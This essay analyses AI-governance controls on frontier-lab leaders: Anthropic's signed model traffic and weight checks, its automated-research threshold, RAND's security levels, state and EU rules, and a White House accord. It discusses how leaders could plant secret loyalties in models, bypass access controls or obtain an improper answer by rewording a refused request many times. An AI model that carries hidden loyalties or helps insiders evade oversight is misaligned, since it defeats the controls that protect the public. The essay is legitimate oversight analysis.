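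In February 2026, Anthropic named several candidates for what it calls "moonshot" security research. Some of them might have restrained leaders more directly than the two projects it chose. One was a system in which everybody, including researchers, would reach models only through a software interface and never handle the raw weights. Another was continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles. Anthropic instead chose a prototype of an extremely secure research environment and a way to verify which model had produced a given output. It may be pursuing the rejected ideas elsewhere, since its list of projects covered only this programme.

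### Signed model traffic

The verification project has produced a working control. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had begun signing all of its internal traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Signing attaches a cryptographic mark that a receiving system can check, and it had already caught one extremely rare and harmless glitch. Anthropic had also built a prototype that runs on its live systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights.

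Anthropic started the project out of concern that sophisticated attackers might break in and modify a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve their own goals. A leader could try the same thing from the inside, so the check is useful against leaders too, but only for some of the things they might do:

| What a leader might do | Would signing or the weights check reveal it? |
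|---|---|
| Alter a model's answers on their way to colleagues | Probably, as long as the leader cannot produce valid signatures |
| Secretly replace the approved model with a modified one | The weights check should, unless the leader can get the modified weights approved |
| Have a secret loyalty trained into the model before its approval | No, because the outputs really do come from the approved weights |
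| Use an approved model for a forbidden purpose | No, because the mark identifies the source of the text and not its purpose |
| Copy the weights and run them on private machines | No, because that traffic never passes through Anthropic's systems |

The entries are inferences from Anthropic's short description of the technology. They depend on who holds the signing keys and who maintains the list of approved weights, and Anthropic has not published who does either. A chief executive who could order an engineer to add a model to the list would get past the weights check without breaking any cryptography.

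Even so, the control has an advantage over approval rules. Once the engineers who run it have fixed the reference weights, the same comparison runs on every output, so nobody has to remember to be suspicious of a senior person. To get around it, the leader would have to involve somebody else or leave a change in the list, and either could be discovered later.

### The threshold statement of November 2026

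Anthropic's recommendation on chief executives applies once AI dramatically speeds up research. On 10 November 2026, the company stated that it had reached that point in a document for investors, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As Zinner quotes the passage, Anthropic based the determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

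There are two ways to reach the policy's threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, and automation must plausibly explain it. The baseline is the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

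A doubled pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which together amount to a ninefold scale-up. A doubled pace would therefore bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scale-up in a single year. The trend must also look likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic added in July that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

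Expectations matter because a company may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened. Anthropic warned investors of this risk on 26 October, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, the company wrote in the same revision that it might soon meet the threshold for AI significantly accelerating research and development. It had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, and it was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

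Preserving human control would not necessarily restrain a chief executive, who could be the human in control. A rule that a person must approve each step of automated research could leave that person with more power than any research director has now. A revised policy would need to specify which people, and how many, must agree.

### What the policy requires at the threshold

The November statement does not turn the recommendation into an obligation. It brings Anthropic's own plans for automated research into play, and GovAI reads the company's commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap. Most were well advanced by then:

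| Plan for this threshold | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security research | Anthropic considered the goals of both projects broadly achieved and had begun to put some of the extra controls into use |
| "Eyes on everything" | Due on 1 January 2027, 52 days after the statement |
| Systematic alignment assessments | In use, although Anthropic had retired the related goal |
| Internal red-teaming that beats its bug bounties | Complete; an automated system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons |
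| Risk Reports with external review | Next report due by about mid-February 2027 |

Of these, only "eyes on everything" clearly covers the conduct of people inside the company. In the roadmap, Anthropic said its models could plausibly reach this level "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have met most of the goals by then. The models reached it slightly early, before Anthropic had finished the goal that mattered most for leaders.

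The policy requires Anthropic to discuss in each Risk Report whether it has crossed a threshold and, "as relevant", whether it is meeting the corresponding recommendations. A report that omitted the recommendation on insiders would be difficult to defend when Anthropic had already announced that it met the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still approve the report without the Board or the trust, unless the report justified a shortfall largely on the grounds that rivals did no better.

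In its February report, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold and "thus do not require the corresponding mitigations". Its evidence included a survey of 16 technical staff, none of whom thought Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR, a non-profit evaluator that had access to private material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

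In August the margin was much smaller. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, according to Zinner, and METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold scale-up in a year instead of an 81-fold one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

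By its own estimate, therefore, Anthropic did not need to apply the recommendation on insiders in August. It could not have claimed that its controls were strong enough to meet the recommendation, because its protections for model weights still did not cover insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. It could only have argued that its models were not yet capable enough for a malicious insider to cause a catastrophe with them, an argument that gets weaker with each generation of models.

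### Review by outsiders

Outside review is required when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board and the trust can each decide that the redactions prevent this, so the chief executive cannot block a review by disagreeing.

The phrase "highly capable" applies to a model that Anthropic concludes has met the threshold. The November statement was based on models that did not yet exist. A day earlier, Anthropic wrote in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The company could therefore have met the threshold while none of its models had, and a Risk Report on those models alone might not trigger the compulsory review.

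The gap may not matter much. In its plan for this threshold, Anthropic promises external review of its Risk Reports without the condition about highly capable models, and the trust can request a review of any report. The trust had not done so for the August report, as thezvi notes with some disapproval.

A reviewer who saw the unredacted text could ask how Anthropic restrains its chief executive, since the policy invites recommendations for reducing risk further. The public might learn little from the answer. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason would not apply to a list of who can override the controls, but Anthropic also allows redactions for public safety.

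### When rivals' behaviour creates a duty

The recommendation could become close to an obligation through Anthropic's commitments about its competitors. The policy describes three situations.

If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "along the lines of" its industry recommendations. It must delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead. In that case the sentence about the chief executive would have real force, although "along the lines of" allows Anthropic to substitute other measures. Anthropic would struggle to show clear evidence of such a lead while OpenAI and Google are training models of comparable strength.

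If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is expected to have one soon, can make an equally strong safety case, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection and again delay if necessary. This duty does not arise if even one of those competitors cannot make such a case. Because the duty concerns overall protection, Anthropic could offset weak controls on its chief executive with stronger controls elsewhere.

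The last commitment, the most practical for leaders, applies when a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make "a significant effort" to match it, though it need not delay anything. If a competitor convincingly restricted its own chief executive, Anthropic could be required to try to do the same.

The better-known policies of Anthropic's rivals contain no obvious counterpart to its sentence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to the chief executive as the person who makes the final decision on a release, and xAI's promise about Grok's prompt mentions only "employees". These are only a few prominent documents, and a rival may restrict its leaders without saying so publicly. But Anthropic's commitment requires strong evidence that the competitor has the safeguard, so an unpublished restriction would probably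 not trigger it.

Anthropic may also hold back when none of these situations applies, and it has done so. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay on 30 November. The company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause does not by itself stop a company from using its new models internally. While it lasts, the most capable models may be available mainly to insiders, the people the recommendation is about.

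## The argument that insider programmes are aimed at ordinary staff

Few published documents contain anything like Anthropic's sentence about restricting the chief executive. One explanation is that AI companies took the idea of an insider-risk programme from institutions that worried about their staff, and that such a programme has no obvious place for a leader. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

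1. The designers of insider-risk programmes have in mind theft, espionage and sabotage by employees.
2. The people who run a programme answer to the company's leaders.
3. Leaders have means and motives for misusing AI that ordinary staff lack.
4. The controls that companies have published do not make up for this.

If all of this is true, the published controls give outsiders little assurance about leaders. This conclusion doesn't imply that any leader has done wrong or that companies have no private controls on their leaders, so some objections to stronger claims don't apply to it.

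### Whom RAND pictures

RAND (2024) based *Securing AI Model Weights* on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The guide has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 3 is the first to include insiders, whom RAND lists as "disgruntled employees" alongside criminal hacking groups, terrorist organisations and industrial spies. The insider programme it recommends consists of background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and training in how to report a suspicious colleague.

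Leaders have other parts to play:

| Level | What RAND recommends | The leader's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Management publicly backs a security mindset | Ally |
| 3 | Staff can easily report security risks to leadership | Recipient of reports |
| 3 | Several people, including a key executive such as the head of information security, approve each full copy of the weights | Approver |
| 4 | The security team has "unreasonable" power to resist leadership, developers and others | Source of pressure |
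| 4 | Staff know how to report suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior official is involved | Suspect |
| 5 | Guards and counterintelligence support protect senior officials from threats and extortion | Possible victim |

The claim that insider programmes are designed only against employees is too strong, because RAND treats a senior official as a possible culprit. But a company that stopped at level 3 would adopt the measures that depend on its leaders being trustworthy and neither of the two that guard against them.

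One of the 38 attack methods in RAND's catalogue, "organizationally approved access", requires some or all of a company's executives to cooperate with an outsider, who may pay the organisation for access, often covertly. RAND's experts estimated how likely each method was to bring an attacker closer to the model weights of an average technology company with basic security. For the class of attackers that includes major criminal groups, they gave bribing or persuading staff a 60–80% chance and approved access a 20–40% chance. For the best-resourced states, both were above 80%. The attacker in approved access is still an outsider. RAND's example is Carnivore, an internet wiretap that the FBI used with court authorisation, which is very different from a chief executive wanting a model for personal use.

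This is partly because RAND's guide covers the theft and copying of weights, but not secret changes to a model or misuse through its legitimate interfaces. A leader can do both without stealing or copying the weights. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to the techniques behind models, they kept its five classes of attacker.

Still, a control can stop people its designers never thought about. At level 3, RAND suggests letting approved researchers run any code on the weights but take out only a gigabyte of results each per month. RAND advises companies to assume that a tenth of a model's full size, or less, could be enough for a thief. A tenth of a one-terabyte model is 100 gigabytes, so a chief executive and three loyal engineers, each using a full quota, would need 25 months. The quota would slow them as much as it would four disgruntled employees, provided that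 neither the chief executive nor the engineers can raise it.

### What government guidance covers

Official US definitions of insider threat are broad enough to include leaders. The National Insider Threat Task Force, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), defines the threat as an insider using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The head of an agency has authorised access and could use it to do that.

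Pistillo and colleagues describe six well-known insider cases, and none of the people involved ran an agency. Edward Snowden and Harold Martin were contractors, Chelsea Manning was an army analyst, Terry Childs was an engineer who denied San Francisco control over part of its own network, Ana Montes was a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Robert Hanssen was a senior FBI official. This may reflect who gets caught and prosecuted as much as who does harm, but people who design insider programmes learn from the cases they know about.

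The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its main guide to insider threats in September 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the guide still concentrates on managing a workforce, through behavioural warning signs, coordination with human resources and care over hostile departures. The additions include hybrid work and the use of AI to deceive employees. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA wrote the guide for the security and personnel staff who run programmes and for leaders at any level. DISA, a US defence agency, also addresses senior leaders in its *Insider Threat Job Aid*, describing them as having a vital role in the programme.

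SecureWorld notes that CISA's acting director had recently uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security. The episode is relevant even without bad intent, because the exception let the head of the agency send sensitive files somewhere that most staff presumably could not. CISA does not mention the episode in the guide.

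Internal auditors take a somewhat wider view. *Auditing Insider Threat Programs* (2026), a guide from their professional body, the IIA, lists fraud among the main insider risks, along with sabotage, data theft and espionage. Accountants learned to suspect managers through their work on fraud, so an insider-risk programme that took fraud seriously would have a reason to scrutinise senior managers as well as ordinary staff.

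### Whether a leader can be an insider threat at all

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* offers outside organisations a generic definition of insider threat as the potential for an insider to use authorised access, or an understanding of the organisation, to harm that organisation. This suggests a basic objection to expecting insider-risk programmes to cover founders' decisions. On this view, if a company lawfully decides to give its founder a copy of a model, the founder has not stolen it, and anything wrong with the decision is a matter for directors, shareholders and regulators rather than the insider-risk programme.

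The objection is right about decisions that a company properly makes. If a board approves the reckless release of a model, no insider has acted against the company. The objection also explains some of what security policies leave out, since they are an odd place to write rules for a board.

The objection is much weaker when applied to individual executives, because most of them do not own the company. Anthropic's chief executive has an economic stake of about 1.4%. If he took a private copy of the weights without the company's authority, he would be taking other people's property, just as an engineer would. The objection is strongest at a company with one dominant owner, such as xAI, but even there other shareholders have an interest in what happens to the models.

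Criminal law does not settle when insiders' use of their access is illegal. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether that law covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold. A prosecutor would presumably find it even harder to show that a chief executive lacked authority.

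The objection also depends on who must be harmed. In the Task Force's definition, the injured party is the United States, so a contractor's chief executive who used authorised access to damage national security would be an insider threat even if every director had approved. CISA's generic definition covers harm to the organisation, which excludes conduct that benefits the company while harming everyone else. The worry about frontier models is closer to the Task Force's definition, because a misused model could hurt people who have nothing to do with the developer. Anthropic's recommendation uses catastrophic harm as its test, whether or not the company is the victim, which is probably why it covers a chief executive so easily.

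Companies would also still need an insider-risk team if they called the problem corporate governance. Directors meet a few times a year and mostly consider what managers bring them. Security staff watch the servers every day, and would see in the logs that someone had made a private copy of the weights long before a board paper mentioned it.

### Whom the security team answers to

The claim that programme staff answer to the leaders is the easiest to establish, since official advice points that way. In guidance published earlier in 2026, CISA asks organisations to embed insider-threat teams in their existing structures, in keeping with their risk tolerance and culture, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*. This is sensible advice for most purposes, because a team that the lawyers and the personnel department ignore will not learn much. But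 senior leaders have the most influence over a company's risk tolerance, so they help decide how suspicious the team should be, even though it might one day need to investigate them.

At level 4, RAND calls for a security team with a veto, on paper and in practice, over product and network decisions that would weaken security. The veto would help against an impatient chief executive, but it would protect against a malicious one only as far as the person who holds it is safe from being fired.

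Security staff do not become accomplices by reporting to a chief executive, and colleagues often notice when something is wrong, but they would probably find it harder to notice in a chief executive. RAND cites a Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking sensitive material, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Many of the usual warning signs, such as odd hours, unexplained travel and curiosity about projects outside one's own job, are normal for a chief executive. A monitoring system that learned what is normal for each person would therefore have little to detect, and an analyst who did see something strange would have to raise it with a manager who also ultimately reports to the chief executive.

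### What leaders can do that staff cannot

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most extensive case for worrying about leaders. They name the leaders of frontier AI projects, together with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to attempt a coup with the help of AI. They give three reasons why AI would make one easier:

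- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them alone.
- Leaders could build secret loyalties into systems that other institutions then adopt.
- A few people could have exclusive use of systems that surpass human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

Secret loyalties in AI systems matter only once institutions such as governments and armed forces use the systems widely. That condition is closer to being met than it was in April 2025. Pistillo and colleagues report that by June 2026, AI models were running on classified US networks and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had more than 1.3 million users. Most of that use presumably has little to do with commanding troops. But in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson argued that a plotter would need only 10% of an automated force to be secretly loyal if the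 other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

Exclusive access is the most awkward of the three for a security team, because a leader could obtain it by tightening security. Forethought expects that chief executives might demand sole use of the best systems on security or productivity grounds. One of RAND's main recommendations against insider threats is to reduce the number of people with access, so a chief executive who cut the list to a few allies could present it as good practice.

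Banerjee and Aarne study the integrity of AI models, meaning that nobody has secretly changed them. They consider four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, AI systems with goals of their own, and terrorists. They judge states the most likely and insiders moderately likely, and among insiders they single out executives. They argue that a sudden jump in capability could expose executives to unprecedented temptation or pressure to subvert the most powerful systems, and they cite a scenario by Kastner in which the chief executive of an AI company quietly takes over the world.

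Proponents of this argument think executives face weaker constraints than other insiders for three reasons. The first is management override, meaning that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls. The other two help to hide it. Senior leaders can justify unusual access as a business need, so an engineer who asks for the complete training data has to explain why, whereas a chief executive can say it is for a board meeting. They may also influence the internal reviews that would otherwise catch them.

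Banerjee and Aarne warn about executives, but the typical insider in their summary table is motivated by ideology, foreign recruitment or personal grievance, and is limited mainly by their individual access and expertise. Ideology might fit a chief executive who believes that nobody else can be trusted with a powerful model, but the rest describes an employee. If even they picture the insider this way, it is not surprising that companies do too.

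They cite three precedents: Theranos, whose founder deceived investors about its blood tests; Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests; and Enron, whose executives hid its debts. They conclude that concentrated power without accountability creates substantial risk. The cases support that general point, but none of them depended on access to a protected asset. The people responsible mostly used the company to deceive outsiders, which gives some support to the view that the problem is one of governance. Volkswagen is also a doubtful example of senior leaders overriding controls, since how much its most senior managers knew has been disputed for years.

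The closest match is Enron, whose board waived the company's code of conduct in 1999 so that the chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with Enron. Those partnerships helped to disguise the company's finances. The directors had approved this formal exception based on what managers told them.

Banerjee and Aarne concede that junior researchers and engineers are dangerous too, because they work directly with training pipelines, data and weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's. The argument therefore shows that leaders are a different risk, not necessarily a greater one. A company that moved its whole insider-risk programme from engineers to executives would probably become less safe.

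Another objection is that there is no public evidence that the leader of any frontier developer is planning a coup. Forethought's argument does not depend on such a plan. Leaders have ordinary reasons, such as productivity, to want AI that does as it is told, and some of them might think about seizing power only after they had a clear opportunity. If so, controls would help by preventing that opportunity from arising. But this reasoning would justify suspicion of anyone with a powerful job, and it doesn't show how likely the danger is. Banerjee and Aarne don't rate executives separately from other insiders, and I know of no way to calculate the odds from three corporate scandals.

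### Accomplices

The strongest reply is that executives usually cannot do these things themselves. Many would not know how to alter a training run, and some have no account on the systems involved. They need help from other people, who may refuse or speak out. Davidson told AXRP that people who seize power have always depended on large numbers of helpers, which limits what they can do. In Ghana, a military government eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society would not cooperate.

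An executive looking for an approver needs only one willing person, so a large pool helps. When a plot needs a whole team, a larger team makes it harder to carry out, because a single member who speaks out can end it. The table gives the chance that nobody speaks out, if each member independently has the same probability of doing so.

| People the plot needs | Each has a 5% chance of speaking out | Each has a 20% chance |
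|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 1% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 2 | 90% | 64% |

The percentages in the headings are invented, and the precedents suggest that the real figures vary a great deal. Former Theranos employees took their concerns to regulators and the press. Volkswagen installed cheating software in its cars for years, and it came to light after outside researchers tested the cars on the road. People are also less likely to speak out when they do not understand what they are part of, and a careful executive would give each of them a small, innocent-looking task.

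AI that replaces staff would weaken the objection considerably. If a plot needs two people instead of ten, and each has a 20% chance of speaking out, the chance of keeping it quiet rises from 11% to 64%. In Forethought's account, a chief executive could eventually direct an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and have that generation do the same to its successors, "without any humans knowing". Anthropic's threshold statement suggests that companies are moving towards replacing staff with AI for commercial reasons.

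AI systems could be better or worse accomplices than people, depending on how their developers train them. Forethought wants the systems that do AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get round security, and a model trained this way might refuse more dependably than a nervous engineer. But a company's leaders help decide how its systems are trained. In one of Forethought's scenarios, some engineers want a system to have ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that the system should follow any legal instruction because limits would harm productivity. Although nobody in the scenario is plotting anything, the company ends up with AI systems that will insert a secret loyalty on request, as long as the law does not forbid it.

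Asking repeatedly is also easier with a machine than with a person. If a model refuses 999 out of every 1,000 differently worded versions of an improper request, someone who tries 1,000 versions has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000). An engineer would remember refusing and might tell a friend, but the model's refusals would exist only in the logs, so they would protect the company only if someone outside the executive's control read them.

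Existing programmes are poorly equipped to detect this combination. Pistillo and colleagues note that most official frameworks describe an insider as a person, and so may not cover AI models that have the same access as staff. They recommend testing and continuously monitoring the models, as agencies already do with people. Their concern is misaligned AI, whose goals differ from what its developers or deployers intended. An AI that faithfully carries out a chief executive's improper order is not misaligned in that sense, unless "developer" means the company and its rules rather than the person in charge. A company could therefore update its programme to cover AI agents and still miss one that follows such an order.

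### Controls that companies may keep private

The public record supports the claim that published controls leave a gap. Anthropic does not promise to stop insiders who can get access to the systems that process its weights, and its published approval rule would allow a chief executive's subordinate to approve the chief executive's request.

Companies may have good reason to keep any stricter controls private. RAND recommends that at level 4 a company treat the details of its model weight security as sensitive and run some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. A company that followed this advice would publish less as its security improved, so a lack of published detail does not show that its protection is weak.

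This justifies hiding how a control works, but it is a poor reason to hide whom it covers. A hacker would learn almost nothing useful from the sentence "no employee of any rank can approve their own access". Publishing it might even make executives safer. RAND wants guards for senior officials because criminals or states might threaten them to get the weights, and there is less reason to threaten someone who is known to be unable to hand over the weights. Attackers might turn to the security engineers instead, but a company can publish the rule without naming the engineers.

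Companies may have secret controls on their leaders, so a lack of published controls does not show that leaders are unconstrained. The modest conclusion still holds, because a control that outsiders don't know about gives them no assurance. Forethought, which wants security to be "robust against senior executives", admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. A secret safeguard would be easier to remove because no outsider would notice.

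### When an omission is evidence

Outsiders have to draw inferences from what companies don't publish, because they have little other evidence. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) quote the International AI Safety Report's remark that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments", meaning a developer's use of its own models. They think developers could plausibly be running those models with minimal scrutiny, but add that there is no public evidence either way.

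A company's failure to mention a control is stronger evidence that the control doesn't exist if the company would probably have mentioned it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has a binding control on its chief executive, and that a company without one would never claim to have it. If companies with such a control mention it 20% of the time, silence lowers the probability only to 44%. If they mention it 90% of the time, silence lowers it to 9%.

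So an omission is telling when the author was already dealing with the same subject, had something to gain from mentioning the control and would have given nothing away. It means little when the document is about something else, or when the missing detail would help an attacker. Some of the omissions in the public record fall on each side:

| What is missing | Would the company probably have mentioned a control? | How to read the silence |
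|---|---|---|
| A rule that sends complaints about Anthropic's chief executive to the Board | Yes. Its policy has such a rule for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, and publishing another would be harmless | A gap in the published rule |
| The chief executive in Anthropic's own plan for automated research | Yes. The recommendation that names the chief executive is in the next column | No commitment beyond the general word "insiders"; private practice unknown |
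| Who may approve access to Anthropic's weights | Perhaps not. Attackers could use the answer, and the company redacted a footnote on this control | Weak evidence |
| Misuse by leaders in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* | No. The company was assessing what a model might do on its own initiative | Almost no evidence |
| Who can lift a halt order in OpenAI's Control Room, in two short news reports | No. The journalists may have left it out | No evidence about OpenAI |

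A company can reasonably leave a detail out of a public document because attackers will read it, but that reason does not apply to its own trustees or to a reviewer who has agreed to keep the answer confidential. If the company refused to say whether the chief executive can approve their own access, the trustees or reviewer would be right to assume that the answer is yes.

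## Outside checks that could reach a chief executive

Trustees and reviewers can draw conclusions from a refusal to answer only if they have a right to ask. At most companies the chief executive has a large say in who gets that right, so the most important checks are those that would hold even if the executive objected. These rest on a statute, a contract the company cannot quietly drop, or a person the executive did not choose and cannot dismiss.

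### State law in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, apply to companies that train the largest models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the two texts as substantially identical. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". It must also review its safeguards before it uses a new model extensively internally, and report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

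No chief executive can waive these duties, and a leader's private use of an unreleased model counts as internal use. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. The company writes its own rules, and the law requires it to follow them. If a framework barred everyone from opening the model weights without a second person's approval, a chief executive who opened them alone would put the company in breach of state law. The same act would be lawful if the framework allowed exceptions approved by senior leadership, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to add such an exception.

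The California law requires the framework to cover security practices that protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Internal parties" is broad enough to include a founder with no job at the company. But a leader's own approval may count as authorisation, which is the same gap as in the rules for nuclear weapons.

California's legal definition of catastrophic risk is a poor fit for what a leader might do. It covers the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A cyberattack personally directed by a chief executive would have human oversight, so the last category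 might not cover it.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company would therefore not have to report a private copy of the weights that a founder kept at home and never used.

SB 53's whistleblower clauses are more promising. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but they need not share a report with an officer or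 director accused in it. The law partly fills a gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no special route for complaints about its chief executive.

The whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If the chief executive told an infrastructure engineer to copy the weights, the engineer might not qualify. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected illegality, but that law would help little if the company's framework allowed the copy. New York's Act has no whistleblower chapter, so staff there also depend on general labour law.

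The penalties are small, and they fall on the company. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's duties for large developers start at $500 million in annual revenue, so the state's maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

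Neither Act requires a named officer to sign anything. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### The European code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to "protect against insider threats", including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that don't sign must show compliance some other way.

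The code's measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably obtain it. This wording covers most chief executives. Anthropic's 2025 footnote used a similar test to exclude people who could request access from its promise, whereas the code includes them in its checks.

The code requires a background check, which would probably find nothing wrong with a chief executive. Its other measures include training staff to report insider threats and checking training data for signs of tampering. The data check could expose an attempt to give a model a secret loyalty if the people running the check were free to report what they found. The code also asks signatories to assign oversight of the most serious risks to the board in its supervisory role or to another independent body, separate from executive managers.

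The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that limit is at least 15 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order a recall, but neither power would help much against a leader who uses a model that is not on sale. Delaney and colleagues add that the AI Act does not specify whether it covers purely internal use.

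### Why certifying the accounts is not enough

US securities law imposes duties on whoever is chief executive. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. They confirm that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud, however small, by managers with a significant role in those controls. A wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic's executives took on these duties when the company listed its shares.

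A chief executive's certification covers the company's controls over financial reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission's definition of these controls includes preventing the "unauthorized acquisition, use or disposition" of a company's assets, but only where the loss could have a material effect on the financial statements. Copying a model's weights might not change the accounts at all, because the original stays on the company's servers and developers generally record most of the cost of training as a research expense. A chief executive could therefore copy the weights and still truthfully certify the controls.

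A newly listed company does not have to assess its financial controls until its second annual report, so Anthropic's first assessment is likely to come in early 2028.

The law might still apply to a chief executive indirectly. If a company told investors that nobody could access the model weights alone, but its chief executive had a private exception, the statement could be materially misleading and the certification false. A listed company therefore has a reason to check its claims about access before publishing them, or to make fewer.

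A legislature could require the chief executive to certify each quarter that nobody, including the chief executive, has used the weights or a model without safeguards outside the published rules. An outside auditor would test the claim and report to directors who are not managers. A dishonest executive might sign anyway, but the false certification would be a crime, and one much easier to prove than misuse of a model.

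### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies made promises to President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI. All except Brockman are chief executives, the people an outside check would have to reach.

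The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The White House added dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
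| End of January 2027 | Bring basic in-house standards for the controls into effect, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish. Each company picks its own auditor, and the published terms do not specify what the auditor may see. An auditor can report a problem but cannot stop it.

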